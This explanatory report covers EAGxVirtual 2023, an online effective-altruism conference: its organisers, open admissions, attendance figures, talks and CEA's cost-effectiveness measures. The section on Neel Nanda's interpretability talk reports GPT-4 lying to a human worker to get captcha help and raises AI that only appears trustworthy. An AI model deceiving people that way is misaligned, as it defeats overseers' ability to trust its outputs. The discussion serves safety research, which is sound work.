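# EAGxVirtual 2023: attendance, programme and outcomes

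## What the conference was, who ran it and who came

EAGxVirtual 2023 was a free online conference for people interested in effective altruism. It ran from Friday 17 to Sunday 19 November 2023, with talks, workshops, a career fair and one-on-one meetings. Its organisers reported that more than 1,300 people joined. EA Anywhere, an online community group, hosted it with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that funds and runs many of the movement's events.

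Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to identify the world's most pressing problems, find the best solutions and put them into practice. Their causes include global health, animal welfare and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

### EA Global and EAGx

CEA runs its own conference series, EA Global. The "x" in EAGx marks a community-organised version, as it does in TEDx. Both kinds usually last two or three days and are similar for attendees. They differ in who organises them, whom they admit and who pays, as CEA explains on the event page, *EAGxVirtual 2023* (2023). CEA staff choose the content of an EA Global, process the applications and produce the event. Community organisers do all of that work for an EAGx, while CEA provides funding and support such as access to its event app.

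EA Global is mostly for people who have a solid grasp of EA's core ideas and are taking significant action on them, often in their jobs. EAGx conferences are primarily for people who know the core ideas, want to learn what to do with them, and live in or come from the region where the conference takes place. An EA Global ticket costs $500 by default, with reduced and free tickets for people who need them. Most EAGx events offer a free ticket and ask attendees to consider donating.

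EAGxVirtual 2023 was organised and priced like other EAGx conferences, but its audience was different. It was not tied to a region, and its organisers did not require applicants to know anything about EA.

### The host and the team

In a 2021 review of EA Anywhere, Jurczyk and Mubarak described it as a virtual "local" group for people without local groups. They were then recruiting a full-time organiser, whose salary would come from a CEA community-building grant, so CEA money would support the host as well as the conference series. EA Anywhere's *Effective Altruism Anywhere* lists the group's regular activities as discussion meetups, reading groups, coworking sessions and social events such as game nights.

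By the spring of 2023 the group had also become a meeting point for other online EA communities, having absorbed a dozen separate Slack workspaces. In *EA Anywhere Slack*, Berezhnoi and Agarwalla (2023) reported that it had 360 weekly active members there at the end of April, up from 210 before the merger. The conference was several times larger than that. They named hosting EAGxVirtual among the group's main services to EA's online communities.

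Berezhnoi (2023) announced the five-person organising team in *Apply Now* on 20 September. Sasha Berezhnoi led the event. Dion Tan was responsible for content, Nguyen Tran for volunteers, Zian Bonoan for publicity and communications, and Amine Challouf for what the team called stewardship.

"Stewardship" here meant a programme of ambassadors, experienced community members whom newcomers could ask for advice. According to Berezhnoi's forum profile, Berezhnoi was EA Anywhere's community director and had co-founded EA Russia. Berezhnoi had previously attended the conference, and credited the 2020 edition with providing a mentor and next career steps.

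CEA's events team supported the five. Two weeks before the event, one of its staff joined Berezhnoi and Tan to take questions from prospective attendees in the thread *Curious about EAGxVirtual* (Rodriguez, Berezhnoi and Dion, 2023).

### The theme and the case for meeting online

The theme was "Taking Action Anywhere in the World". In the announcement, Berezhnoi described EA as both reaching findings and acting on them, and said the main goal was to help attendees find their next steps wherever they lived. The team wanted content useful outside Western countries, and speakers who could show how people from very different economic and cultural backgrounds had found ways to act.

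The online format suited this theme. Professional EA activity is concentrated in a few hubs, and the organisers believed that people who live elsewhere often do not know which opportunities exist or whom to ask. An in-person conference can help them only if they can get to it. The organisers advertised that attending EAGxVirtual required no visa or airport, and Berezhnoi listed money, work, health and family as other reasons people cannot travel. The announcement also quoted Seth Baum, who attended the 2022 edition and found its geographic diversity substantially better than that of in-person EA Globals. He recalled a single conversation with people from Moscow, Australia, India, Tanzania and Costa Rica.

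Berezhnoi implied in the announcement that newcomers would gain little from being able to attend if no experienced people came. Part of it appealed to "highly-engaged" members, who could easily have gone to an in-person event instead. It asked them to list on their profiles what they could help with, to encourage first-time attendees to write to them, and to write first if necessary.

### Admissions and the "Open EA Global" proposal

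Attendance was free and the organisers set no cap on numbers. They said they would not judge applicants on previous involvement in EA or knowledge of it. In September Berezhnoi expected to approve the majority of applications, and by early November Rodriguez and colleagues said they accepted the "vast majority". The exact acceptance rate was not published. CEA accepted 84% of applicants to EA Global in 2024, so EAGxVirtual probably differed more in who chose to apply than in the share it accepted.

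Berezhnoi said the policy was as close as the team could get to the proposals in "Open EA Global". In that 2022 piece, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed that EA Global drop its admissions process and let in anyone who wanted to come. He compared the roughly 1,500 people at the most recent EA Global with 10,000 at the American Psychiatric Association's conference and 13,000 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and concluded that EA Global was small by choice.

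Alexander thought the choice did harm in several ways. Rejection left committed people angry or miserable. He also thought nobody could reliably identify promising applicants. In his early twenties he was teaching English for a company in Japan that soon went bankrupt, and he doubted that any selector would have chosen him. Selection also favoured people who fitted the movement's current idea of promise, even though the movement hopes to discover causes it has overlooked. Some people, including Alexander, never applied because they feared taking a place from someone who would use it better. When he raised this in a group of five, two others said they had stopped applying for similar reasons.

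Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at CEA, replied with the main objection. EA Global is primarily a networking event, and attendees consistently rate one-on-one conversations as its most valuable part. The people most in demand for these conversations are those who can offer jobs or mentorship. Nathan argued that they would be less eager to attend an unselective event, and that if they came, they might spend their time on less valuable conversations. He added that newcomers would often do better to learn the basics first. He also cited a survey from the 2022 San Francisco conference, in which 53% of respondents wanted the event to stay the same size, 34% wanted it larger and 14% wanted it smaller. He acknowledged that the survey only covered people who had already been admitted.

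Alexander doubted that a bigger crowd would get in the experts' way. He pointed out that a specialist in plant-based meat at EA Global is already surrounded by AI researchers and epidemiologists, and has to plan meetings anyway. He suggested opening the conference but restricting the networking app. Nathan answered that many useful conversations happen by chance, outside the app, and that having two classes of attendee would cause more hurt feelings than it prevented.

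Open admission was less of a burden on experts at EAGxVirtual than it would have been at a crowded in-person event, because most one-on-one meetings began with a request through the app, which the other person could decline. The worry that experienced people would stay away applied just as much online, and the appeal to highly engaged members suggests that the organisers took it seriously. But EAGxVirtual could not settle the argument about EA Global itself, which stayed selective and remained an option for anyone who preferred it.

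Two days after the announcement, Patrick Liu raised the scruple Alexander had described, in almost the same words. Liu, who could already attend in-person events, asked whether going to the virtual one would take a spot away from someone else. Berezhnoi replied that there was no cap and encouraged Liu to apply.

Everyone still had to apply by the end of 16 November. Berezhnoi said a thoughtful application would help people get more out of the conference and help the team understand its audience. Nathan had said that admissions processes in general also let organisers screen out people who have caused trouble at past events. In the comments on *Who's interested in an EA unconference style virtual convening*, someone asked why a virtual conference needed applications at all, and another commenter replied that such screening was probably the reason. The questioner accepted this but said parts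 of the form felt more like proving one's fidelity to EA than a check for troublemakers.

### How many people came

The organisers published four figures for 2023 at different times, and each counts something different.

On 22 September, Berezhnoi forecast 1,000 to 1,500 participants, based on previous editions. Berezhnoi (2023), in *EAGxVirtual*, reported 600 applications by 2 November, from people representing over 70 countries. On 19 November, Berezhnoi (2023), in *Progress Open Thread*, wrote that more than 1,300 people had joined, which is the figure people usually quote for attendance. When the organisers announced the 2024 edition, they said that 1,400 people had registered the year before.

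It isn't clear how the last two figures relate. If "joined" means took part, then about 93% of those who registered showed up, which seems high for a free event that people could easily skip. "Joined" may instead mean something closer to signing up or opening the event app, in which case the two figures could be the same count taken at different times. The 1,300 figure also wasn't final, because Berezhnoi posted it early on the Sunday, with most of the day's programme still to come. A fair reading is that 1,300 to 1,400 people signed up, and that the number who watched a talk or held a meeting is unknown.

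The country figure is based on the 600 applications received by two weeks before the event. If 1,400 people eventually registered, at least 800 of them applied later, so the figure covers less than half of the final group. The final number of countries was presumably no lower, unless many early applicants dropped out, but the organisers do not seem to have published an updated count. The map in the same post of where participants came from has the same limitation.

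No public breakdown of attendees by region or by first-time attendance has turned up, and the evidence from the weekend itself is anecdotal. A CEA staff member who ran a workshop for first-time attendees recalled people from 12 countries there, including India, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Finland and Canada, and thought the list was probably incomplete. Berezhnoi wrote that "many" of those who joined were at their first EA conference, but gave no percentage.

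The 2022 edition was smaller. Berezhnoi (2022), in *Progress Open Thread*, reported before the weekend was over that almost 900 people had joined. *Save the date* (2023), the organisers' first notice of the 2023 event, rounded this to 900 participants from 75 countries. The two "joined" figures are the best available comparison because they come from the same person, in nearly the same words, at the same stage of the event. They imply growth of more than 40%. The country figures can't be compared this way, because 75 describes participants and "over 70" describes early applicants. The 2023 conference was similar in size to each of the three in-person EA Globals of 2022, which had roughly 1,300 to 1,500 people each according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*.

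CEA reported over 1,000 participants from more than 75 countries for 2024. This suggests a fall from 2023 but does not establish one, because "over 1,000" is only a lower bound and may count people more strictly than "joined" did. According to the announcement *EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), the organisers also streamed more than 30 hours of talks to anyone, registered or not, so a count of attendees would have missed some of the audience. In 2025 CEA took over organising the event and renamed it EA Connect. A local group's invitation, EA South Africa's *EA Connect Watch Party* (2025), advertised the conference as bringing together more than 3,700 people, but this promotional figure is weak evidence of how many took part.

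### Groups that attended together

Some people attended the online conference in groups. By 6 November 2023, groups in several countries had told the organisers that they planned to meet in person and follow it together. One of these local organisers, Michael Ripa, had booked two university rooms, one for livestreams and group activities and the other for one-on-one meetings and quiet reflection. He asked how to make the day feel like an in-person conference. Berezhnoi recommended shared lunches, time for setting goals and plenty of space between people on calls, because two people in the same online meetup would otherwise hear each other both through their headphones and across the room.

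Berezhnoi thought such gatherings were especially valuable in regions with unreliable infrastructure, where a home connection may fail but a group can book a room with fibre internet at a university or coworking space. Without such a room, some members could not follow the conference at all.

EA Barcelona held the best-documented viewing, in a city where connections were not the problem. It took place at MOB Caterina, according to a photo caption in *The reality of long term EA community building*, by Anthony L and Melanie Brennan, the group's community builder. Fourteen people came, at a time when the group had about 20 active members. Brennan reported that the viewing rated among the group's most valuable events of the year. She thought that only a small minority of the 14 would have attended from home, and that they would have found it much less rewarding. This is an organiser's guess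 about her own event, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a shared room can attract people who would not attend from home even with free admission and a good connection.

The group held another viewing in 2024, with discussions and a free vegan lunch. According to the invitation, EA Barcelona's *EAGxVirtual Conference* (2024), signing up for the viewing did not register people for the conference itself. If the same was true in 2023, some people at that year's viewing followed the conference without being counted among the 1,400 who registered.

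## The programme, including AI safety and governance

The programme opened at 10 am UTC on Friday 17 November and closed at 11:59 pm UTC on Sunday. Friday had a career fair and introductory sessions for people fairly new to EA. Saturday and Sunday had full schedules, each starting at 7 am UTC, and the event page, *EAGxVirtual 2023*, advertised more than 30 hours of live-streamed content across those two days.

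Berezhnoi announced a schedule with a break from 2 am to 7 am UTC on Sunday, so Saturday's sessions presumably ran past midnight, for up to 19 hours. This suited people in the Americas, since the break began at 6 pm on Saturday in California. It was worse for East Asia and Australia, where the break ran from 10 am to 3 pm on Sunday in Singapore and from 1 pm to 6 pm in Sydney. Berezhnoi told attendees that coming for a single day was fine, and registered attendees could watch recordings of what they missed.

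### What attendees did

A prospective attendee asked the team what people do at a virtual conference. Rodriguez and colleagues answered that it varied a lot, but the main activities were watching talks, having one-on-one meetings, wandering around a virtual venue and going to meetups. They suggested that newcomers try all of them and take breaks from the screen.

Swapcard, the event app, hosted both the talks and the one-on-ones. The team planned to open it to attendees on 6 November, eleven days before the event started. Attendees wrote a profile describing their work, what they wanted to discuss and what they could help others with. They could then browse other profiles, send messages and propose meeting times. The app also had the final schedule and live video, with a discussion feature where viewers could type questions for the speaker.

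Attendees could have unplanned conversations in Gather Town, a virtual venue where each person moves a small figure around a map and talks to whoever is nearby. An existing community, EA Gather Town, helped to provide the space, which stayed open throughout the weekend. The organisers sent people to EA Anywhere's permanent Slack workspace for written discussion, because attendees tend to abandon a conference's own Slack as soon as the event ends.

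Several smaller formats filled out the schedule:

- Office hours were sessions in which a speaker or an organisation took questions.
- Meetups brought together people who shared a cause or a background.
- Lightning talks were short talks by attendees, who could apply to give one after the team had accepted them to the conference. At EAGxAustralia in 2022 such talks lasted about eight minutes.
- The ambassadors covered different cause areas and could comment on attendees' career plans.
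- A workshop called "First-timers at EAGx", at 3 pm UTC on Friday, helped newcomers set goals and plan their weekend.

The career fair took place in Gather Town on the Friday. Attendees could see the participating organisations in Swapcard, but the list did not include every organisation at the conference. In the comments on *Apply Now*, the organisers explained that some organisations were holding office hours at the weekend without joining the fair, while others were joining the fair without holding office hours.

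The fair drew more people than anything else on the programme, according to AllisonA, Dion and colleagues (2024) in *Updates for EAGxVirtual 2024*. They gave no headcount and were promoting the next year's fair, but as organisers they were in a position to know. The fair's popularity makes sense, since the conference's main goal was to help people find their next steps. Attendees could also watch recordings of the talks later, but had to be at the fair to speak with recruiters there.

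### The main speakers

Berezhnoi announced five main speakers two weeks before the event:

| Speaker | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Singer | Moral philosopher | The most pressing moral issues facing humanity |
| Bruce Friedrich | President, the Good Food Institute | Longtermism and alternative proteins |
| Carl Robichaud | Co-lead on nuclear policy grantmaking, Longview Philanthropy | Why nuclear weapons had reached a turning point |
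| Olga Kikou | EU office head, Compassion in World Farming | Ending the "cage age" in EU farming |
| Neel Nanda | Research engineer, DeepMind | Open problems in mechanistic interpretability |

Two of the five talks were about farming and one was about AI. No transcript or summary of the talks by Singer, Robichaud or Kikou has been found. CEA wanted to review the footage and check with speakers before making any recordings public. Friedrich's talk was posted on YouTube, with automatic captions that record nearly all of it. A recording of Nanda's talk also exists.

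### Friedrich on meat and the long-term future

Longtermism is the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a key moral priority. Most longtermists worry mainly about threats such as AI and engineered pandemics. In *Longtermism and Alternative Proteins*, Friedrich (2023) argued that they should also worry about meat production.

Friedrich began with the 80% rise in world meat production over the previous 27 years. He cited eleven peer-reviewed forecasts for 2050, which ranged from a further 62% rise to more than two and a half times the current level. Campaigners had spent about 50 years telling people about meat's effects on health, animals and the environment. Friedrich, a vegan since 1987, thought this had helped but had no prospect of reversing the trend, especially in countries where people are becoming richer and still eat far less meat than Americans do.

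Friedrich's alternative was to change how meat is made. Plant-based meat uses plant ingredients to reproduce the taste and texture of animal meat. Cultivated meat is animal meat grown from a small sample of cells in a bath of nutrients. Friedrich compared both to electric cars. He argued that cities should be more walkable and have better public transport, but people will still buy more cars as they get richer, so the cars have to be cleaner. He expected both kinds of meat to become cheaper than ordinary meat eventually, because farming animals wastes so much feed. By his figures, a chicken eats nine calories for every calorie of meat it yields, and a cow eats forty.

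He connected this to existential risk using *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of various existential catastrophes over the next century. Ord holds that any risk above 1 in 1,000 should be a central global priority. He puts climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000.

Friedrich argued that the Paris targets are out of reach unless meat consumption falls, and that plant-based beef causes about a tenth of the direct emissions of ordinary beef and uses about a twentieth of the land. He also thought Ord's estimate of pandemic risk was too low. Ord reasons from the fossil record, which suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 2,000 per century, so today's pandemic risk would have to be at least 20 times higher to reach 1%, which he finds unlikely. Friedrich disagreed because animal farming has grown about 35-fold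 since the 1800s by his count, and factory farms now keep huge numbers of nearly identical animals with little resistance to disease. He cited a 2020 report in which 13 specialists listed seven likely causes of the next pandemic, with demand for animal protein first and intensive farming second. He concluded that the risk could plausibly be 1 in 100, or at least 1 in 1,000.

The argument is weak where it moves from more pandemics to more existential risk. The specialists were listing causes of the next pandemic, which may be very different from one that could end civilisation. Ord's estimate is for pandemics of the latter kind, and a twentyfold rise in outbreaks would raise that risk twentyfold only if the same share of outbreaks became catastrophic. Medicine has also improved a great deal since the 1800s. Friedrich never estimated how much a switch to alternative proteins would reduce either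 risk, which a longtermist would need to know to compare his cause with others.

His conclusion was fairly modest, though, asking only that alternative proteins be *a* priority. In an earlier version of the talk, given in London and also transcribed under the title *Longtermism and Alternative Proteins*, he said he would not try to convince anyone that they were on a par with AI risk or engineered pandemics. He was mostly addressing people who spread their effort across several causes, such as civil servants and advisers to donors. He also asked for donations to the Good Food Institute, which depends entirely on philanthropy and which he recommended as an excellent place to give.

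The host had promised live questions, but the recording goes straight from the talk to the virtual applause. Friedrich had invited anyone with a better strategy for reducing meat consumption to tell him, which they could do at his office hours immediately afterwards.

### Nanda on mechanistic interpretability

Nanda's talk is the only one about AI safety that can be identified by name. The 51-minute recording appears in a video listing, *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, with the subtitle "a whirlwind tour". No transcript has turned up, but Nanda had already given two closely related talks that year. One was at EA Global London and is included in Bergman's *EAG Talks*, a podcast feed of conference recordings. The other was a Google seminar on 20 June with the same title as the virtual talk, Nanda (2023), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The argument and examples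 below come from the London talk, except for superposition, which comes from the Google seminar. The virtual talk probably covered much of the same material, but its examples may have differed.

Engineers train a neural network on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, but nobody can read off from those numbers how the network does its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later talk by Nanda (2024), gives the field's core hypothesis, which is that models learn algorithms people could understand, but training gives no incentive for those algorithms to be legible. Nanda compares the work to recovering source code from a compiled program, which only a machine can read easily.

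Nanda's first case study in London came from his own research. He had trained a very small network to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the answer is 17. He trained it on about a third of all possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After much more training on the same data, it abruptly began to get the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Nanda wanted to know why it happens.

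He looked first at how the network represented its inputs, and found that it had turned each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, in effect placing the numbers around a circle. On the simplest such circle, 70 is 70/113 of a full turn and 60 is 60/113. Rotating by both gives 130/113, which is a full turn plus 17/113. Full turns make no difference, so the rotation ends at 17, the right answer.

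The network combined the rotations with identities from school trigonometry. Writing *A* and *B* for the angles of the two inputs:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

It then scored every possible answer, with angle *C*, based on cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is largest when *C* matches the combined rotation. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out more clearly from its neighbours.

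Plausible explanations of a network are easy to invent, so Nanda tested this one by deleting the parts of the network that the algorithm should not need. Performance did not collapse, and in some cases it improved. The algorithm also explained the grokking. The network had built the trigonometric method gradually, over a long period when its test results barely changed. The results jumped only once the method was good enough and the network had dropped its memorised answers.

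Nanda used the "induction head" to connect research on a network that does one kind of sum with research on language models. Researchers first found this mechanism in tiny language models. It finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If "Neel Nanda" has appeared several times in a text, "Nanda" will probably follow the next "Neel". The same behaviour also appeared in models with 13 billion parameters, where it seems to be an important part of how they use earlier text to improve their predictions. Nanda warned that this describes only the simplest form of the mechanism, and that real models are messier.

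Through superposition, a network can represent more features (properties of its input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature a pattern of activity across many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. This makes it hard to understand the network by working out what each neuron responds to.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Their activity can be plotted as a point on a plane, with three features assigned directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along each of the others gives −0.5. If the network treats negative readings as zero, it recovers the feature perfectly. When two features are active at once, each reads only 0.5, so the network loses some accuracy. The arrangement is therefore useful when features are rarely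 active together, as is true of most topics in ordinary text. Large networks can represent far more features this way, because a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

In London, Nanda mainly hoped that this research could help audit AI systems for safety. If a company built a human-level AI that behaved well in every test, the AI might be trustworthy or it might be very good at telling people what they want to hear, and researchers couldn't tell which from its outputs alone. Nanda pointed out that GPT-4 had already lied to a human worker during a test to get help with a captcha. If researchers could read the computation behind an answer, they might be able to tell honesty from deception. None of the examples above comes close to doing this. In a note introducing the talk's transcript, Nanda wrote that the whole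 project might be doomed, and that giving such a talk created some pressure to make the field sound tidier and more promising than it was.

He also wanted to recruit, and the London talk was partly an advertisement for his list of 200 open problems. For people new to the work, he recommended some of these problems, such as training a small network on a simple task and trying to work out its algorithm. This suited a conference about acting from anywhere, since a project of that size does not need a large laboratory.

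Researchers have since made some progress on superposition with sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to split a model's activity into separate features. Even so, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with Nanda among its 29 authors, concluded that the field still had to solve many problems before it could deliver most of its practical benefits. The review called for better methods and more clarity about how to use them for specific goals.

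### Other sessions on AI

The only other AI safety session on record is a meetup. AllisonA and colleagues named it among the most popular meetups of 2023, along with those on global health and development, farmed animal welfare, mental health and mid-to-late-career professionals. They gave no attendance figures for these meetups and did not say whether the list was ranked.

There is no available record of a talk, workshop or office hour on AI governance, but that is weak evidence that there was none. Berezhnoi promised "many more talks and workshops" beyond the five main ones, and only attendees could open the final schedule, which was in Swapcard. Bergman's feed has governance talks from other conferences, including one from EA Global London in 2024 on the global South's role in reducing AI risks, but it has no episodes from EAGxVirtual 2023, so it isn't evidence either way. The British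 government had hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park only two weeks before the conference, so it would be surprising if the programme had nothing on governance.

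## What attendees got from it, and how that was measured

No retrospective, survey results, count of one-on-one meetings or budget for EAGxVirtual 2023 has turned up. Organisers of some other EAGx conferences did publish theirs. *EAGxNYC 2023*, for example, gives an average rating of 8.94 out of 10 for a conference in Manhattan that August. CEA says it surveys attendees after every EAGx conference, so it probably has similar figures for the virtual one.

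Attendees' public accounts consist of three comments in the thread that Berezhnoi opened on the Sunday morning. Joseph Lemien described talking with someone from Mercy for Animals, an animal protection charity, about food systems in Southeast Asia, and possibly learning more than in any other conversation at an EA Global or EAGx. VictorW hesitantly wrote to almost everyone in a particular affiliation group to ask for brief input, and received more replies, and warmer ones, than expected.

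The third comment came from Ollie Rodriguez, the CEA staff member who ran the first-timers' workshop. Rodriguez met someone who had taught English in China for a decade and wanted to know how to contribute. Rodriguez also joined a discussion among group leaders from Barcelona and Indonesia about which language to use for their introductory courses.

These three accounts of good conversations are believable, and the one between Barcelona and Indonesia would have been hard to arrange in person. But three people are about 0.2% of the 1,300 who joined, and one of them worked for the conference's funder. Berezhnoi had asked specifically for good news, such as useful lessons and changed plans, so anyone who found the weekend dull had little reason to write. None of the three reported a new job, project or change of plan of their own.

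### What CEA counts

CEA's main measure is the "connection", a person whom an attendee feels comfortable asking for a favour as a result of the event. This can be someone new, or someone the attendee already knew but would not have approached before. The favour can be small; CEA gives the example of contacting the person about a blog post an attendee plans to publish.

An "impactful connection" is one that might speed up the attendee's path to doing good, for example by leading to a job or a collaboration. Attendees decide for themselves which connections qualify, and they may have very different standards.

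"Likelihood to recommend" is the average of attendees' answers, from 0 to 10, when asked how likely they are to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests. It measures satisfaction, but it doesn't distinguish well between EA conferences because most score close to 9. CEA's EAGx events averaged 8.9 in 2024. CEA described 2022 and 2023 as similar but didn't give a separate score for the virtual event.

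At the end of a conference, CEA asks attendees how many connections they made. It asks again in a follow-up survey, along with open questions about what came of those connections. In late 2024, CEA said it sends the follow-up three to four months after the conference and that roughly 5–10% of attendees respond. For a conference of 1,300 people, that would be 65 to 130 responses.

### How the 2022 edition scored

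The best evidence about EAGxVirtual comes from the year before. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (July 2023), Rodriguez analysed a survey of about 500 people who had attended events in the second half of 2022. They answered in February and March 2023, three to eight months after their event.

Rodriguez mainly wanted to compare five in-person EAGx conferences with seven small retreats that CEA had funded. Attendees reported getting about the same value from both, but the conferences cost about $880 per person and the retreats about $1,573. EAGxVirtual was so much cheaper than either that Rodriguez discussed it separately, in an appendix.

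Besides counting connections, Rodriguez read every written answer and gave it "impact points":

| Reported outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a project in an EA cause area | 50 |
| Getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA organisation | 20 |
| Shifting focus to an EA cause area | 10 |
| Meeting a collaborator for a future EA project | 5 |
| Meeting someone who inspires them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously | 1 |

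Many pleasant outcomes, such as meeting a like-minded person, scored zero. Rodriguez then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. The scale is steep because Rodriguez expected a few outcomes to account for much of the value. The top three stories at each event did make up 20–55% of its total score, but a steep scale makes such a result more likely.

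The next table compares the virtual conference with the in-person average. Its last three rows come from dividing the cost per person by the figures above it.

| | EAGxVirtual 2022 | In-person EAGx, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections per person | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Impactful connections per person | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Impact points per person | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Cost per person | $50–80 | about $880 |
| Cost per connection | $14–22 | about $113 |
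| Cost per impactful connection | $33–53 | about $267 |
| Cost per impact point | $125–200 | about $800 |

A conference would average 0.4 impact points if one person in 50 found a job through it and nobody else reported anything that scored, or if 40% of attendees met someone inspiring and nothing more came of it. The average alone can't show which is closer to what happened.

Rodriguez concluded that virtual attendees got about half as much value at around a tenth of the cost, which made EAGxVirtual "far and away the most cost-effective event" the programme ran in that half-year. One commenter thought this could be the most important finding of the analysis and wished it had not been in an appendix. Rodriguez replied that an earlier draft had put it at the top.

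The cost per attendee is $50 counting everyone who registered, and $80 counting only people who were online for at least a few hours. The $80 figure better matches the count of 3.7 connections per person, because that count comes only from survey respondents, who had presumably attended long enough to think of themselves as attendees. Dividing $50 by 3.7 assumes that people who registered but never showed up also made 3.7 connections each. So $22 per connection is more realistic than $14, and even $22 is too low if people who ignored the survey made fewer connections than those who answered it.

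If the 2022 costs of $50 per registration and $80 per active attendee are based on the same total, roughly 62% of those who registered were online for at least a few hours.

At the 2022 rate of 3.7 connections each, 1,300 people would make about 4,800 connections. This is an illustration, not a 2023 result. If 62% of the 1,400 people who registered in 2023 were active, the same rate would give about 3,200. The rate may also have changed. In CEA's 2020 data, first-time attendees made fewer connections than returning ones, and nobody has published the share of first-timers in 2022 or 2023.

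### Whether cheap connections are worth having

Jack, a charity director, objected in the comments on Rodriguez's analysis that almost anything looks cost-effective if it costs little enough. One for the World, a charity that promotes effective giving, had put on an online conference for 75 people for $200, though Jack did not know anyone who thought the online format was any good. At under $3 a head, that conference would have needed only one connection for every eight attendees to match EAGxVirtual's $22 per connection.

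EAGxVirtual did much better than that, since people reported about half as many connections as they did in person. But the objection shows that the ratio is a poor guide to what CEA should do next. The cost of one in-person place would pay for at least 11 virtual ones, which is only useful if 11 more people want to come. EAGxVirtual already admitted nearly everyone who applied, so money probably didn't limit its growth.

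Other commenters pointed out that the ratio also leaves out attendees' time. One guessed that a virtual weekend takes about half as much time as an in-person one, and Rodriguez thought that sounded right. If so, the two formats produce about the same number of connections per hour. Suppose a virtual attendee spends 10 hours, an in-person attendee spends 20, and an hour is worth $20. The full cost per connection is then about $76 online and $164 in person, or about twice as much instead of five times. For people whose time is very valuable, such as the experienced members the organisers were trying to attract, the relative difference nearly disappears.

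Another commenter, who had set up the Gather Town space, thought that counting connections favours events where people have many "amiable and forgettable conversations". After about five EA conferences, the number of people they would still ask for a favour six months later had fallen to almost zero, but nearly everyone from one retreat a decade earlier was still a friend. They suggested taking into account how big a favour people would do for each other, and for how long.

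Rodriguez's data offer some reassurance here, because people reported about as many connections in the follow-up as they had at the end of the event. Rodriguez therefore trusted the raw count more than the other measures. The reassurance is limited because people who had forgotten the conference were probably less likely to fill in the survey, and those who felt able to ask a connection for a favour may not have asked for one.

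A few high scores can strongly affect the points system's results. At a commenter's suggestion, Rodriguez capped all scores at 5, which affected 18 answers. This raised the in-person conferences' cost per point, adjusted for what would have happened without CEA's support, from $1,219 to $1,639. The retreats stayed at about $1,700, so most of the conferences' advantage over them had come from those 18 people. Rodriguez still thought it reasonable to give such outcomes a lot of weight, since jobs and new teams are what the events are for. No capped score for EAGxVirtual was published, so it isn't clear how much of its gap with the in-person events also depended on a few people.

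Counting connections can also understate the value of a conference where people mostly learn. Rodriguez (2023) grouped the same survey's written answers by type of benefit in a companion piece, *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* Learning came up more often than connections, even though the survey had specifically asked about connections. Rodriguez still leaned towards organisers focusing on connections, because people can learn about careers and causes online but have few other chances to meet in person.

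That reasoning is less convincing for a virtual conference, where nobody meets in person. CEA's figures for the 2020 edition also suggest this. Fewer people made important connections than at EA Global London in 2019, but many more changed their minds about something, especially first-time attendees.

### A survey with a comparison group

All of these figures depend on attendees judging what a conference did for them, and people who enjoyed a conference may be inclined to think it useful. The organisers of EAGxAustralia 2023, an in-person conference in Melbourne that September, tried to avoid this problem by asking attendees about their recent behaviour and current attitudes shortly before the conference and again six months later. They did not ask what effect the conference had had. They put the same questions to people who had not attended, most of whom they reached through EA Australia's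 mailing list and Facebook groups.

38 attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys. The committee compared the two groups on 20 numerical measures, including donations, the priority people gave to different causes, and how recently they had volunteered or applied for a job at an EA organisation. The committee subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally.

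Attendees and non-attendees showed no significant difference on 19 of the 20 measures. The exception was donations, which fell by more than half among non-attendees and barely changed among attendees. The committee attributed this to the wording of the question, which asked about the previous six months. Many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June, and June fell within the first six-month period but not the second.

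One of the null results concerns connections, CEA's main measure. The committee asked attendees and non-attendees how many people in the EA community they knew well enough to ask a favour, which is close to CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees started with an average of about 13, and the committee found no significant rise relative to non-attendees. If attendees had each gained the seven or eight connections that people typically report from an in-person EAGx, and had kept these as well as their old ones, the average would have risen by more than half. New connections may have faded, or may have replaced old ones that would have faded anyway.

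The main objection was that the survey was too small. Researchers who commented on it estimated that it had only about a 23% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points on its scales, which is roughly what one person in five moving up a step would produce. A study would need around 200 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance.

CEA's events team welcomed the study but did not expect to change its approach because of it. The team said it mainly wants a few attendees to find new jobs, projects or collaborators, which a survey of average behaviour could easily miss. If one attendee in ten had a major change of plans, the 38 would have included only about four of them. The committee accepted this was possible, but thought it should not distract from the lack of evidence that most attendees had changed.

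The Australian result can't be applied directly to EAGxVirtual, which had a different format and many newcomers, who had more room to change. But EAGxVirtual was large enough for a better version of the study. About 14% of the Australian attendees completed both surveys. At the same rate, about 200 of the 1,400 people who registered for EAGxVirtual would have done so. Finding a comparison group of that size would probably have been harder.

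### What later editions kept and changed

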